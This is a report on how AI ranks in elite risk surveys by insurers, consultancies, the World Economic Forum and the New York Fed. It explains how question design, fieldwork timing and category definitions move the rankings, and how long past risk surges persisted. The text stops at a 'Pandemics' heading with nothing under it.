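# How fast elite risk rankings swing after technology shocks, and what that means for AI forecasting

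## What do elite risk rankings measure, and who answers them?

An elite risk ranking is a list of dangers ordered by surveys of executives, risk managers, investors or invited experts. Insurers, consultancies, central banks and the World Economic Forum publish these lists one to four times a year. "Elite" refers to the respondents' positions, not their forecasting skill. AI now appears on most of the main lists, but its rank varies widely.

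Two of the lists came out on the same day, 14 January 2026. The German insurer Allianz ranked AI second among business risks, up from tenth a year earlier, with 32% of responses naming it (Allianz 2026). The Forum ranked "adverse outcomes of AI" 30th out of 33 on its list of the most severe risks over the next two years, according to its press release, which the Danish news agency Ritzau carried. Neither ranking was a mistake, because the two organisations had asked different people different questions, some weeks apart. A forecaster needs to know those details before using either result.

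### One survey, three places for AI

The World Economic Forum sends its Global Risks Perception Survey to its own network of academics, business people, officials and members of civil society. According to the method appendix of its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), respondents answered between 12 August and 22 September 2025. The Forum received 1,564 responses and kept 1,302, discarding those that took less than two minutes, those with no answer beyond the demographic questions, and apparent repeats.

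The Forum asked these respondents more than one question about the same list of 33 risks. It asked them to pick the one most likely to cause a material crisis worldwide in 2026, and counted the picks. It also asked them to rate the severity of each risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. Severity meant harm to populations, the economy or environmental resources on a global scale. In total, 1,105 people rated at least one risk, and the Forum ranked the risks for each period by their average rating.

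AI therefore has three different ranks in one survey. It came eighth among the crises that respondents expected for 2026 (Carrier Management, an insurance trade magazine, 2026), 30th for severity over two years and fifth for severity over ten. Nearly the same people answered all three questions in the same six weeks, so neither the choice of respondents nor the news at the time can explain much of the difference. The time horizon explains the rise from 30th to fifth, since nothing else about the rating question changed. It cannot explain the gap between eighth and 30th, because 2026 falls within the two-year period. That gap must come from the form of the question. The 2026 ranking counts first choices, so a minority who think AI is the most likely crisis can put it eighth, whereas the severity ranking averages all the ratings, including those from people who gave AI a two or a three.

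Allianz's question differs from both of these. For its Risk Barometer, Allianz surveyed 3,338 people in 97 countries and territories in October and November 2025. They were customers, brokers and trade organisations, along with risk consultants, underwriters and claims experts, some of them from Allianz's own companies. Each chose an industry they knew well and named up to three risks as the most important. An underwriter thinking about a manufacturer's next twelve months can name AI for ordinary reasons. Allianz's chief economist, Ludovic Subran, mentioned unreliable systems, intellectual-property misuse and uncertainty over who pays when automated output causes harm. None of these has to amount to a global crisis. Carrier Management attributed the contrast between the two lists to Allianz asking about risks to business while the other organisation asked about crises on a global scale.

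### The other instruments

The French insurer AXA looks further ahead and also surveys the public, whom the other organisations leave out. For its *Future Risks Report* (2026), the polling company Ipsos asked 4,345 experts in 62 countries and regions and 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries to rank 20 risks by their potential impact on society over the next five to ten years. The experts put AI and big data first and the public put them second. Because respondents order their choices, AXA can report both the share who place a risk in their top five and the much smaller share who place it first. The 16% that Claims Journal (2024) reported for geopolitical instability, up from 9%, was the share of experts who placed it first.

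Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York run a much smaller survey, questioning about 20 contacts at broker-dealers, banks, investment funds and advisory firms twice a year. The Federal Reserve Board prints a summary in its *Financial Stability Report*. The contacts say which shocks over the next 12 to 18 months would, "if realized", most damage the functioning of the US financial system. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* counts 20 contacts for March and April 2026 and 23 for the previous autumn. International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026) reported that 87% named AI in the autumn 2026 round, up from 50% in the spring. In a group of 20, each person accounts for five points of that 37-point rise. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, in *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, gave the shares for the next three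 risks as 52%, 48% and 43%. A group of 23 would produce all four percentages if 20 people named AI and 12, 11 and 10 named the next three risks.

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, asks risk managers, auditors and senior executives every quarter which emerging risks concern them most. Its survey had 316 respondents in April and May 2026 (Gartner, 2026) and 308 in the third-quarter edition, according to Gibson's *Gartner warns of new AI-related risks* (2026). The accounting and consulting firm PwC surveys chief executives every year, and its latest edition, *Leading through uncertainty in the age of AI* (2026), covers 4,454 of them in 95 countries and territories. PwC reports the share who consider their company highly or extremely exposed to a significant financial loss from a given threat in the year ahead. That share was 31% for cyber threats, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber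 Risks Among CEOs' Top Worries Amid Weak Short Term Growth Outlook*. In the previous edition, PwC weighted the global figures by each country's GDP, so opinion in the largest economies counted most. KPMG also surveys chief executives every year for its CEO Outlook.

The delays in this table run from the last day of fieldwork, or from the end of the final month of fieldwork if the organisation gives only months.

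| Instrument | Who answers | Question | Horizon | Frequency | Fieldwork and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Risks Perception Survey (World Economic Forum) | 1,302 experts from the Forum's network | Pick the likeliest global crisis; rate the severity of 33 risks from 1 to 7 | Coming year; two years; ten years | Yearly | 12 Aug to 22 Sept 2025; out 14 Jan 2026, after 16 weeks |
| Allianz Risk Barometer | 3,338 customers, brokers and risk specialists | Name up to three most important risks for an industry you know | Year ahead | Yearly | Oct to Nov 2025; out 14 Jan 2026, after 6 weeks |
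| AXA Future Risks Report | 4,345 experts and 24,000 members of the public | Rank 20 risks by impact on society | Five to ten years | Yearly | 2025 edition out in October |
| New York Fed survey | About 20 market contacts | Which shocks, if realized, would most harm the US financial system? | 12 to 18 months | Twice a year | Mar to Apr 2026; out 8 May 2026, after 1 week |
| Gartner emerging-risk report | About 300 risk managers, auditors and executives | Which emerging risks concern you most? | Emerging and "over-the-horizon" risks | Quarterly | Apr to May 2026; out 25 Aug 2026, after 12 weeks |
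| PwC Global CEO Survey | 4,454 chief executives | How exposed is your company to a significant loss from each threat? | Year ahead | Yearly | Sept to Nov 2025; out 19 Jan 2026, after 7 weeks |

The organisations also differ in what they count as "AI", which the table doesn't show. The New York Fed's contacts in spring 2026 were thinking mainly about financial and economic effects, such as share prices, the debt that pays for data centres, and jobs. A manager worried about an AI bubble might well have ticked "market developments" on Allianz's form, where it came tenth partly because of that worry. On the Forum's form, the closest match is "asset bubble burst". Gartner's third-quarter list splits AI into separate entries for AI that discovers software vulnerabilities, companies that misjudge their AI strategy, and companies that lose ground to rivals who use AI better. Two reports that both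 name AI as the top risk may therefore be describing quite separate fears.

### Rank, share, severity and probability

Reports of these surveys use four quantities that journalists easily confuse. A rank is a position in an ordered list, equal to one plus the number of risks that scored higher. A citation share is the percentage of respondents who name a risk. Because Allianz allows each respondent three choices, its shares can add up to 300%. A severity score is the average rating of how bad a risk would be, as in the Forum's two-year and ten-year lists. A probability estimate is a stated chance that a defined event happens by a defined date, for example a 5% chance that a single AI failure costs some listed company more than a billion dollars before the end of 2027.

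Only probability estimates can be well or badly calibrated, because they are the only answers that commit someone to an event others can check. Allianz's 32% means that roughly 1,070 people put AI among their three choices, not that anything has a 32% chance of happening. Every respondent might name a danger they give a 1% chance of happening this year, because it would ruin the firm, while nobody names one that is certain to happen but would cost little.

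None of the surveys in the table collects a probability estimate for AI. The closest is the Forum's question on the general outlook, where respondents choose among five descriptions ranging from "calm" to "stormy". Half chose one of the two worst for the next two years, and 57% did for the next ten. But the descriptions use terms like "moderate" or "elevated" risk instead of numbers, and they cover all kinds of catastrophe together.

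The New York Fed's wording seems to exclude probability, since "if realized" means the contacts should assume that the shock has happened. Their answers suggest that they do not quite follow this instruction. In spring 2026 they still regarded a successful cyberattack as the shock with the most severe potential consequences, yet it was not among the risks they cited most. If they had considered only severity, it should have been near the top. Their sense of what was likely, or of what was in the news after the outbreak of war with Iran, must have influenced their choices. A citation share therefore mixes likelihood, severity and prominence, in proportions that nobody records and that may change between editions.

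### Why a small gain can move a risk many places

Ranks exaggerate some changes and hide others. Suppose an insurer asks 1,000 managers to name their main risks, and a year later the only change is that 30 more of them name AI. AI would climb several places if several risks had been fewer than 30 mentions ahead of it, but would stay where it was if the next risk had been more than 30 ahead.

| Risk (invented) | Share, year 1 | Rank, year 1 | Share, year 2 | Rank, year 2 |
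|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 40% | 1 | 40% | 1 |
| Supply failure | 30% | 2 | 30% | 2 |
| New laws | 17% | 3 | 17% | 4 |
| Storms | 16.5% | 4 | 16.5% | 5 |
| War | 16% | 5 | 16% | 6 |
| Recession | 15.5% | 6 | 15.5% | 7 |
| Fraud | 15% | 7 | 15% | 8 |
| AI | 14.5% | 8 | 17.5% | 3 |
| Fire | 8% | 9 | 8% | 9 |
| Staff shortages | 4% | 10 | 4% | 10 |

AI gains three points and climbs five places, pushing new laws, storms, war, recession and fraud down one place each. The same gain would not have changed the rank of cyberattacks, supply failure or staff shortages, because no neighbouring risk is close enough for them to overtake. Someone could report that managers worry less about war, though exactly as many named it as before.

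The managers in the invented example had choices left over. When respondents have used all their choices, a rise in one risk's share also lowers the shares of others. A manager who has already named three risks for Allianz can add AI only by dropping one. The Forum's question about the coming year allows only one choice, so the shares add up to 100% and one risk's share can rise only if another's falls. With ratings, a respondent can give AI a six without lowering the score for climate change, and the chief executives PwC surveys can say they are exposed to every threat at once. A falling share in the Allianz list is therefore weaker evidence of falling concern than a falling severity score would be.

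The Forum's two-year list ranks 33 risks by average scores between 1 and 7, so the average gap between neighbours cannot exceed six points divided by 32, or about 0.19. In practice it is smaller, because respondents do not use the whole scale. A small change in score can therefore move a risk several places, which matters when interpreting the Forum's January 2026 announcement that economic downturn and inflation had each risen eight positions, to 11th and 21st. Support for a risk can also change without affecting its rank. On Allianz's list, "Changes in legislation and regulation" stayed fourth although a larger share of respondents chose it, and because Allianz marks risers and fallers by position alone, its arrows showed no movement. The gaps near the top of the same list were uneven, with cyber incidents at 42%, AI at 32% and business interruption at 29%.

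### What respondents had seen when they answered

A salient technology shock is a sudden, widely reported event, such as a product release or an attack, that makes a technology prominent in people's minds. It can move a ranking through availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Whether it moves a particular ranking depends first on whether respondents had heard of it when they answered, and the publication date is a poor guide to that. The New York Fed's contacts gave their 87% in September and October 2026, before the latest turmoil around the chipmaker Nvidia, but readers saw the figure in mid-November, alongside news of that turmoil.

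Some shocks happen while a survey is still open. The Bank of Canada (2026) collected 54 responses to its yearly survey of financial risk managers between 23 February and 13 March 2026, and war broke out in the Middle East on 28 February. The published result combines any replies from the first five days, before the war, with the later ones.

The two lists of 14 January 2026 have such a gap, because the Forum stopped taking answers on 22 September 2025 and Allianz began in October. A striking AI event in the first week of October could have influenced all of Allianz's respondents but none of the Forum's. If the Forum keeps to its calendar, its severity scores could not reflect such an event before January 2027, and its respondents would have had about ten months to get used to it before answering.

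## How far and how quickly has AI moved up the lists?

For three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, AI hardly moved on Allianz's list. Then it rose fast on most lists at once. The share of Allianz's respondents who named it rose from 10% to 32% between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025, and the share of the New York Fed's contacts who did so rose from 30% to 87% in the year after that. AXA's experts moved it from fourth place to first. Only the Forum's experts, who last answered in September 2025, left it almost where it was.

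### A slow start among business respondents

The longest series comes from Allianz. Until the 2026 edition, the insurer had no item for AI alone, so respondents who worried about it had to choose "New technologies". Allianz (2023) gave AI, connected and autonomous vehicles, electric vehicles, nanotechnology, blockchain and 5G as examples of that item. It ranked ninth in 2020 and 11th in 2021, according to the ranking history in Allianz (2025), and kept falling until ChatGPT appeared.

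| Edition | Item | Share | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | New technologies | 9% | 12 |
| 2023 | New technologies | 6% | 14 |
| 2024 | New technologies | 9% | 12 |
| 2025 | New technologies | 10% | 10 |
| 2026 | Artificial intelligence | 32% | 2 |

The 2023 edition, published in January 2023, is the last one before ChatGPT. If Allianz kept to the October and November window it has used since, the questionnaire closed at about the time OpenAI released the chatbot. For the next edition, Allianz (2024) collected 3,069 answers in October and November 2023, after a year of heavy news coverage of ChatGPT. New technologies gained three points, returning to the share and rank it had in the 2022 edition.

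Even that recovery may have had little to do with AI. In the 2023 edition, 22% of respondents used one of their three choices on the energy crisis, and a year later only 12% did. Some of the freed choices could have gone to new technologies regardless of what people thought of chatbots. People did worry about AI in late 2023, but respondents could express that worry by choosing other risks. In its commentary on the 2024 results, Allianz discussed AI under cyber incidents, because hackers were writing malware with language models, and also under new legislation and market developments. The following year, when Allianz (2025) questioned 3,778 people, new technologies gained one more point.

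AI's share then rose 22 percentage points, from 10% to 32%. In the same edition, Allianz renamed the item "Artificial intelligence" and gave implementation problems, liability and misinformation as examples. The two figures are therefore responses to different labels, although Allianz's ranking history presents them as one series. The new label gave managers worried about deepfakes of their company an obvious option in 2025 that they lacked in 2024.

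Nobody can tell from these figures alone how much of the 22-point jump came from the new label and how much from a change of opinion, but other answers in the same survey give some idea. In both years the insurer also asked a smaller group, 1,450 people and then 1,084, how AI was affecting their industry. The share who saw more risks than benefits rose from 15% to 19%, and the share who saw more benefits fell from 50% to 44%. Opinion did worsen, but only mildly. This is consistent with the jump, since a manager can expect AI to do more good than harm and still put it among the three dangers that most need attention.

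The results by country suggest that the new label does not fully explain AI's rise either. Every country got the new wording, yet AI came first in Australia, Brazil and Colombia, second in Britain, China and India, fourth in the United States and eighth in France. Allianz's summaries for Germany and Japan do not mention AI among the risks that climbed. A change of name alone should have lifted AI more evenly. Allianz attributes the rise to companies putting AI into their core operations faster than they can govern it. Confirmed AI losses are still few, according to Allianz's *AI Risk*, so respondents were not reacting to a large number of claims.

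AI gained share at the expense of other risks. The shares add up to 274% in both the 2025 and 2026 lists, so respondents made about as many choices as before but moved some of them. Natural catastrophes lost eight points, more than any other risk, after what Allianz called a quieter hurricane season. After a bad season, AI could lose some of its share to natural catastrophes even if respondents were just as worried about AI.

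### Three steps up among investors

AI rose faster among the New York Fed's contacts. In autumn 2025, 30% of them cited it, according to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025), a news item from Wisconsin's institute of accountants. AI ranked fifth then and third in spring 2026, when half of the contacts cited it, according to Newsquawk's *Fed survey respondents put geopolitical risks in top spot* (2026). By autumn 2026 it ranked first, cited by 87%. 4Nieuws' *AI en financiële stabiliteit* (2026), a Belgian news article, gives the underlying counts as seven of 23 contacts in autumn 2025 and ten of 20 in spring 2026.

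The rise began even earlier. Roland (2025), in *US Fed survey finds surge in market practitioners' concerns over AI*, reported that worry about AI had already soared between the spring and autumn rounds of 2025. But Roland's other example, higher long-term interest rates, is a reason for caution. The share of contacts who cited them went from 9% to 43% in the same half-year, dropped to 20% in spring 2026, and rose to 48% in the autumn. With so few contacts, a 37-point rise is less extraordinary than it looks. Unlike concern about interest rates, concern about AI has risen in every round since spring 2025.

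Other risks also rose with AI between spring and autumn 2026. All five of the most-cited risks in autumn had gained 13 to 37 points since the spring, according to figures in International Business Times. Geopolitics and an oil shock, which had led the spring list after war broke out with Iran, fell out of the top five. Some of AI's gain may be attention that had gone to the war in March and April.

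The contacts' concerns about AI changed from round to round. In autumn 2025 they feared that the enthusiasm that had driven up US share prices would reverse, causing large losses and weakening the labour market. By spring 2026 they were also concerned that companies were borrowing to pay for their building programmes. By autumn 2026 the item also covered cyberattacks, including those by skilled state-backed groups and damage that advanced models might do directly, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The 87% therefore covers more fears than the 30% did, and some contacts may have been counted because of a danger that nobody had listed under AI a year earlier.

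They also had measurable growth in borrowing to react to. 信報財經新聞, citing Federal Reserve analysis, reported that bond issues linked to advanced computing had reached $680 billion by October 2026, five times the total for 2023. These made up nearly a third of bonds sold by non-financial companies with good credit ratings, up from less than 6% three years earlier. The growth was gradual, and no single event explains it.

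### The lists that look five or ten years ahead

AXA's experts ranked AI first in 2026, up from fourth in 2025 and ahead of climate change for the first time. The public ranked it second, up from seventh. Both results come from the *AXA Future Risks Report 2026*, which the polling company Ipsos published on 15 October 2026. They are ranks without shares, so they don't show whether AI came first by a narrow margin. Among the experts who placed AI among their top risks, 54% considered it a rapidly emerging risk, and only 9% (3% in Europe) thought public authorities were well prepared for it.

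AI hardly moved on the World Economic Forum's ten-year list, rising from sixth to fifth in the January 2026 edition. On the two-year list it ranked 30th of 33, and any change was probably small, because the Forum's commentary on the risks that had climbed or dropped did not include AI. The one clear rise was on the question about the likeliest crisis of the coming year, where AI entered the top ten in eighth place, so it gained at least three places. But it received 4% of the choices, from about 50 people, and the tenth-placed risk received 3%.

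### Surveys that file AI under something else

Chief executives and risk managers also answer surveys that don't list AI as a single item. Gartner's quarterly list consists of narrow items, so growing worry about AI shows up as more AI items instead of a higher rank for one. In the second quarter of 2026 the top item was AI that discovers software vulnerabilities. *AI dominates the corporate risk landscape* (Gibson, 2026) also listed AI agents acting outside their organisation's oversight, unreliable data and AI-generated content, staff unprepared for AI, and shocks to energy supply. Four of these five items concern AI. Gartner (2026) announced that misjudged AI strategy and losing ground to rivals moved into the top five in the third quarter. AI had little room left to climb, and the worry shifted from attacks towards business rivalry.

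Cybersecurity ranks first in KPMG's survey of 400 chief executives of large US companies, 85% of whom said that cybercrime and cyber insecurity would affect their organisation's prosperity over the next three years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K*). AI appears as a cause of this concern: 78% gave AI-powered social engineering and targeted attacks as a reason for spending more on defence, and 76% gave malware or phishing made with AI's help. Looking only at AI's own rank would miss most of this. The 85% is not directly comparable with PwC's 31% for cyber threats, because PwC asks about a significant loss within a year, whereas almost any large company can expect cybercrime to affect its prosperity somehow within three.

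The steepest annual rise in a large group comes from a survey of 700 senior decision-makers by the law firm Clyde & Co. Hemenway (2026) reported at the end of June, in *Clyde & Co Survey Shows Rapid Escalation of AI, Geopolitical Risks*, that the share who rated technological risk "high impact" rose from 46% to 86% in a year. Yet only a little more than half of the same respondents said that adopting technology, including AI, would pose a significant risk to organisations in the next year, so the level of concern depends on the question.

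### How fast, in common units

The surveys come out at different intervals, so the table below converts each rise to points per half-year and places per year. Points make the rise look larger in some surveys, because an item at 50% has more room to move than one at 10%. The fourth column therefore gives the factor by which the odds (the share who named the risk divided by the share who did not) changed in each half-year.

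| Survey and period | Share | Points per half-year | Odds multiplied by, per half-year | Places per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Barometer, 2023 to 2025 editions | 6% to 10% | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Risk Barometer, 2025 to 2026 editions | 10% to 32% | 11 | 2.1 | 8 |
| New York Fed contacts, autumn 2025 to spring 2026 | 30% to 50% | 20 | 2.3 | 4 |
| New York Fed contacts, spring to autumn 2026 | 50% to 87% | 37 | 6.7 | 4 |
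| Clyde & Co, 2025 to 2026 (all technological risk) | 46% to 86% | 20 | 2.7 | n/a |
| AXA experts, 2025 to 2026 | n/a | n/a | n/a | 3 |
| AXA public, 2025 to 2026 | n/a | n/a | n/a | 5 |
| Forum ten-year list, 2025 to 2026 editions | n/a | n/a | n/a | 1 |

The first rise among the New York Fed's contacts was nearly twice as fast as the jump on Allianz's list when measured in points, but about equally fast when measured in odds. AI rose faster on Allianz's list when measured in ranks, gaining eight places a year compared with four on the New York Fed's, even though the Fed's contacts shifted more by both other measures. AXA's experts could have moved AI up by at most three places, since it started fourth.

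Because of these ceilings, the surveys will soon understate any increase in worry about AI. The New York Fed's figure can rise by at most 13 points, and AI cannot rise at all on the lists where it is already first. The next editions will show small rises, no change or a fall, even if respondents are much more worried.

### What the fieldwork dates rule out

Four events come up most often as explanations: the release of ChatGPT; the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a cheap, capable model in January 2025; Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organisations; and the surge in coverage of extinction risk in September 2026. The table lists them alongside the dates when respondents answered.

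| Date | Event | AI's position in answers collected then |
|---|---|---|
| Oct to Nov 2022 (assuming the usual window) | | Risk Barometer: 14th, 6% |
| 30 Nov 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| Oct to Nov 2023 | | Risk Barometer: 12th, 9% |
| Oct to Nov 2024 | | Risk Barometer: 10th, 10% |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek releases its R1 model | |
| Feb to Apr 2025 | | New York Fed: lower than in the autumn |
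| Aug to Sept 2025 | | Forum: 30th over two years, 5th over ten |
| Sept to Oct 2025 | | New York Fed: 5th, 30% |
| Oct to Nov 2025 | | Risk Barometer: 2nd, 32% |
| Mar to Apr 2026 | | New York Fed: 3rd, 50% |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | |
| Apr to May 2026 | | Gartner: AI that finds vulnerabilities, 1st |
| Sept 2026 | Wave of coverage of extinction risk | |
| Sept to Oct 2026 | | New York Fed: 1st, 87% |

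AI's jump on Allianz's list happened before the last two events, so they can't have caused it. Respondents finished answering in November 2025, about five months before Anthropic restricted Mythos. The ranking therefore isn't a reaction to that model, even where an article from the summer of 2026 reports that "AI now ranks second". Mythos also came too late to have caused the 30% among the New York Fed's contacts or anything in the Forum's 2026 edition.

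ChatGPT was released early enough to have caused every later move in AI's ranking, but it is a poor explanation for a jump that came three years later. If the release itself had frightened business respondents, that fear should have shown in the 2024 edition. It is more believable that ChatGPT led companies to adopt AI, and that adoption later gave their managers problems of their own to worry about.

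Shares in US chipmakers fell sharply within days of DeepSeek's release, which is exactly the kind of event the New York Fed's contacts watch for. Yet when those contacts began answering weeks later, in February 2025, fewer of them cited AI than the 30% who did so in the autumn. The release came too late for the 2025 edition of Allianz's list, whose respondents had finished the previous November. It could have contributed to AI's jump in the 2026 edition, but there the insurer described worries about liability, unreliable systems and compliance, and mentioned a possible bubble only in passing.

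The evidence that an AI event moved a list is strongest for Mythos. Gartner's respondents answered in the month of its restricted release and the month after, and their top item was the danger that the restriction was meant to contain. They may have been worried about it already, so the match in time and subject is strong evidence but not proof. The evidence is weak for the New York Fed's spring round, because the March replies came before the release and the contacts did not yet count cyberattacks among the dangers of AI. By the autumn round they did, and the share who cited cyberattacks as a separate risk had risen from 20% to 43%.

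The September coverage could have reached all or most of the contacts whose answers produced the 87%. It may have made AI come to mind more easily, but extinction does not appear among the worries they gave. The coverage came too late to explain Clyde & Co's figures from June, and it could have influenced AXA's respondents only if Ipsos was still interviewing a few weeks before it published. Allianz's January 2027 edition will be a better test if Allianz questioned people in October and November 2026 as usual, because it will then be the first of the big annual lists with every answer given after the coverage.

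### Why the lists disagree

Autumn 2025 is the best moment for a comparison, because the Forum, the New York Fed and Allianz all collected answers between mid-August and the end of November, and AXA published its 2025 edition in October. AI came 30th over two years and fifth over ten among the Forum's respondents, fourth among AXA's experts, fifth among the New York Fed's contacts and second among Allianz's respondents. Some of this spread reflects different time horizons rather than disagreement. The Forum's two-year ranking is far below the others, but its respondents and AXA's experts are both broad expert groups, and they placed AI only one rank apart when looking five to ten years ahead.

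A short horizon does not explain that by itself, because the New York Fed's contacts look only 12 to 18 months ahead and still ranked AI fifth. Some of them answered in the same weeks as the Forum's experts. The rankings differ because the two groups count different things as AI risks. An investor who fears a crash in AI shares, which could happen next spring, will call it an AI risk if asked an open question about shocks. On the Forum's form, the same fear belongs under "asset bubble burst", which rose seven places on the two-year list, to 18th, so the fear was rising among the Forum's experts as well.

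The World Economic Forum explained the 30th-place ranking in much the same way, saying that respondents saw AI's harms as still distant or as part of more current risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. Respondents' other answers support the first reason. When asked about technological risks in general, 32% expected the next two years to be calm or stable, but only 18% expected the same of the next decade.

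Rankings also depend on who is asked, even within one survey. The public in AXA's survey ranked AI three places lower than the experts did in 2025 and one place lower in 2026, so the gap narrowed while both groups grew more worried. Allianz's respondents think about their own industries, and Allianz sorted their AI worries into operational, legal and reputational risks. Extinction, the danger that newspapers covered widely in September 2026, fits none of these categories, so a rise in Allianz's figure would reveal little about that risk. AI researchers have given their own estimates of the probability of extinction.

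AI's rank depends heavily on how the survey organiser defines its categories. The Forum counts misinformation as a separate risk, which came second on its two-year list and fourth on its ten-year list. Allianz gives misinformation as one of three examples of "Artificial intelligence". If the Forum had grouped them the same way, AI would almost certainly have ranked far above 30th, even with the same people answering in the same weeks.

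## When other risks shot up the lists, how long did they stay there?

Most of the other risks fell back quickly. Five risks other than AI jumped in the New York Fed's survey during 2025 and early 2026 and have since had time to fall. Each lost at least a quarter of its rise within six months, though one, higher long-term interest rates, passed its old peak half a year after that. But cyber incidents have held first place on Allianz's list for five years running. AI has little room left to climb on several lists, so a forecaster now needs to know how long it is likely to stay near the top.

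### Measuring what is left of a rise

Persistence is the part of a rise that is still there in later editions of the same survey. For citation shares, the calculation is:

persistence = (later share − share before the rise) ÷ (peak share − share before the rise)

If a risk climbs from 10% to 50% and falls to 30% one edition later, it has kept 20 of the 40 points it gained, so its persistence after one edition is 50%. Persistence of 0% means the risk is back where it started, a negative value means it has dropped below that point, and a value above 100% means it has passed its earlier peak.

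A list of famous reversals would make every surge look temporary, so the tables below count any risk that gained at least ten percentage points or five places from one edition to the next. When a risk rose several times in a row, the starting point is its share before the first of those rises. AI meets this rule, but its share has not yet fallen, so it has no peak to measure from.

### Oil, war and interest rates

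The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) gives the share of respondents citing each risk in the New York Fed's survey for spring and autumn 2025, and its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) gives the shares for spring 2026. For autumn 2026, Newpost's *Έρευνα Fed* (2026), a Greek news article, lists only the five most-cited risks, with cyberattacks and the sustainability of government debt tied for last at 43%. Any other risk was therefore cited by at most 43%, which sets an upper limit on its persistence.

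| Risk | Before the rise | Peak | One edition later | Persistence after one edition | Two editions later | Persistence after two editions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy uncertainty | 50% | 61% (autumn 2025) | 45% or less | below 0% | 43% or less | below 0% |
| Higher long-term rates | 9% | 43% (autumn 2025) | 20% | 32% | 48% | 115% |
| Geopolitical risks | 23% | 75% (spring 2026) | 43% or less | 38% or less | | |
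| Oil shock | 0% | 70% (spring 2026) | 43% or less | 61% or less | | |
| Private credit | 22% | 50% (spring 2026) | 43% or less | 75% or less | | |

The oil shock rose most suddenly. None of the 23 contacts named it in September and October 2025. Reuters' *Geopolitical risks, oil shock cited as top worries* reported that 70% did after war broke out with Iran. Six months later oil had left the top five, although the danger had not passed. In mid-October, while the survey was still open, the economist Brooks (2026) wrote in *Financial Stability Risk as AI Debt Sinks* that oil prices were rising again because of attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

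The contacts also had reason to worry less. The European Central Bank credits the release of petroleum reserves with keeping energy markets steadier than they would otherwise have been (*Financial Stability Review*, 2026). Brooks judged that financial stress was rising in October but still moderate compared with earlier in the year. Oil's share probably fell both because conditions had improved and because attention had moved elsewhere, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

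Private credit, the lending that investment funds do in place of banks, is a similar case. The share of contacts citing it more than doubled in spring 2026, as investors asked for their money back and some funds limited withdrawals. Funds were still limiting withdrawals in the autumn, and more money was leaving than coming in, according to 第一财经's *美联储发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's November report. Private credit dropped out of the top five anyway, though it may have lost only a few points, since it started from 50%.

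Long-term interest rates show that a risk can fall down the list just before it materialises. In autumn 2025 many contacts feared higher rates, even though yields on US government debt had fallen since April. By spring 2026 yields had edged up, and so had the extra return that investors wanted for holding long-term debt. Both increases should, if anything, have raised concern, but the share of contacts citing the risk fell by more than half as they turned to the war. Yields then rose markedly, and the worry returned in the autumn.

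The table suggests that between none and three quarters of the increase from a surge in this survey remains after six months. The evidence is thin because there are only five cases, and two of them come from the war. The Federal Reserve also compares only the risks that contacts cite most, so a risk that had climbed from 2% to 15% and stayed there would not appear in the table.

### Trade, the worry that came back

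According to the financial news site investingLive, trade was a top concern in the same survey in 2019, during Donald Trump's first term, and dropped off the list after May 2020. It stayed off for about four years. Between August and October 2024, 24 contacts put it back in joint fifth place, and by April 2025 it was first, as investingLive's *Feds Semi-annual survey* reported.

One edition later, by late October 2025, trade had again disappeared as a separate worry, Pete Schroeder of Reuters reported. He wrote that the 61% who cited policy uncertainty included people concerned about trade, the independence of the central bank and the supply of economic data, so much of the worry about trade could have survived under that wider label.

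The merger also makes one row of the table less reliable. Policy uncertainty stood at 50% in spring 2025, when trade was still a separate item, and at 61% once it included trade. The 11-point rise that brought it into the table may be entirely due to the new grouping. By spring 2026, even this broader category had fallen to eighth.

Trade first dropped off the lists for several years because US tariff policy had stopped producing shocks, and it returned when a presidential campaign made new tariffs likely. For a risk like this, persistence over one or two editions is weak evidence about the long run, because concern can fall to nothing and return to nearly its earlier level when the cause returns.

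### What happened on the Forum's lists

The World Economic Forum's rankings offer a longer record. *Global risks, the macroeconomy, and asset prices* (Costola, Donadelli and colleagues, 2022) lists the Forum's top five risks by likelihood and the top five by impact for every edition from 2007 to 2019. A risk that moves from outside the top five to first place has risen at least five places, so the rule identifies it even without the rest of the list.

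The Forum often renamed its risks, which would create false surges if each new name counted as a new risk. To match each risk with a Google search topic, Costola and colleagues decided which names referred to the same danger. For example, they paired "storms and cyclones" with "extreme weather events", and "asset price collapse" with "major systemic financial failure". With their pairings, four risks meet the rule, all on the likelihood list.

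| Risk | Edition in which it took first place | One edition later | Two editions later | Three editions later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storms, later extreme weather | 2011 | outside top five | outside top five | 2nd |
| Income disparity | 2012 | 1st | 1st | outside top five |
| Conflict between states | 2015 | 4th | outside top five | outside top five |
| Large-scale involuntary migration | 2016 | 2nd | outside top five | outside top five |

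Three of the four risks were still in the top five a year later, but only one was there after two years. Extreme weather was the one that dropped out within a year. All five of the likeliest risks in 2011 were new to the list, and all five were replaced in 2012. Opinion seldom changes that completely in a year, so a change in the questionnaire is a better explanation than a year of bad storms. Extreme weather returned in 2014 and stayed in the top two in all six editions through 2019.

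A risk can also fall on the Forum's lists because others have overtaken it. On the two-year list published in January 2026, extreme weather dropped from second to fourth, biodiversity loss fell five places and critical change to the Earth's systems fell seven. On the ten-year list, however, the same three risks took the top three places. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026), which reports these rankings, attributes the short-term falls to competition from geopolitics and national security. Google searches don't rank risks against each other, so interest in several can rise at once. Costola and colleagues found that concern in one category of searches tends to spread to others. On average, about half of the unpredictable movement in a category's search interest over six months came from the other categories.

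### Pandemics

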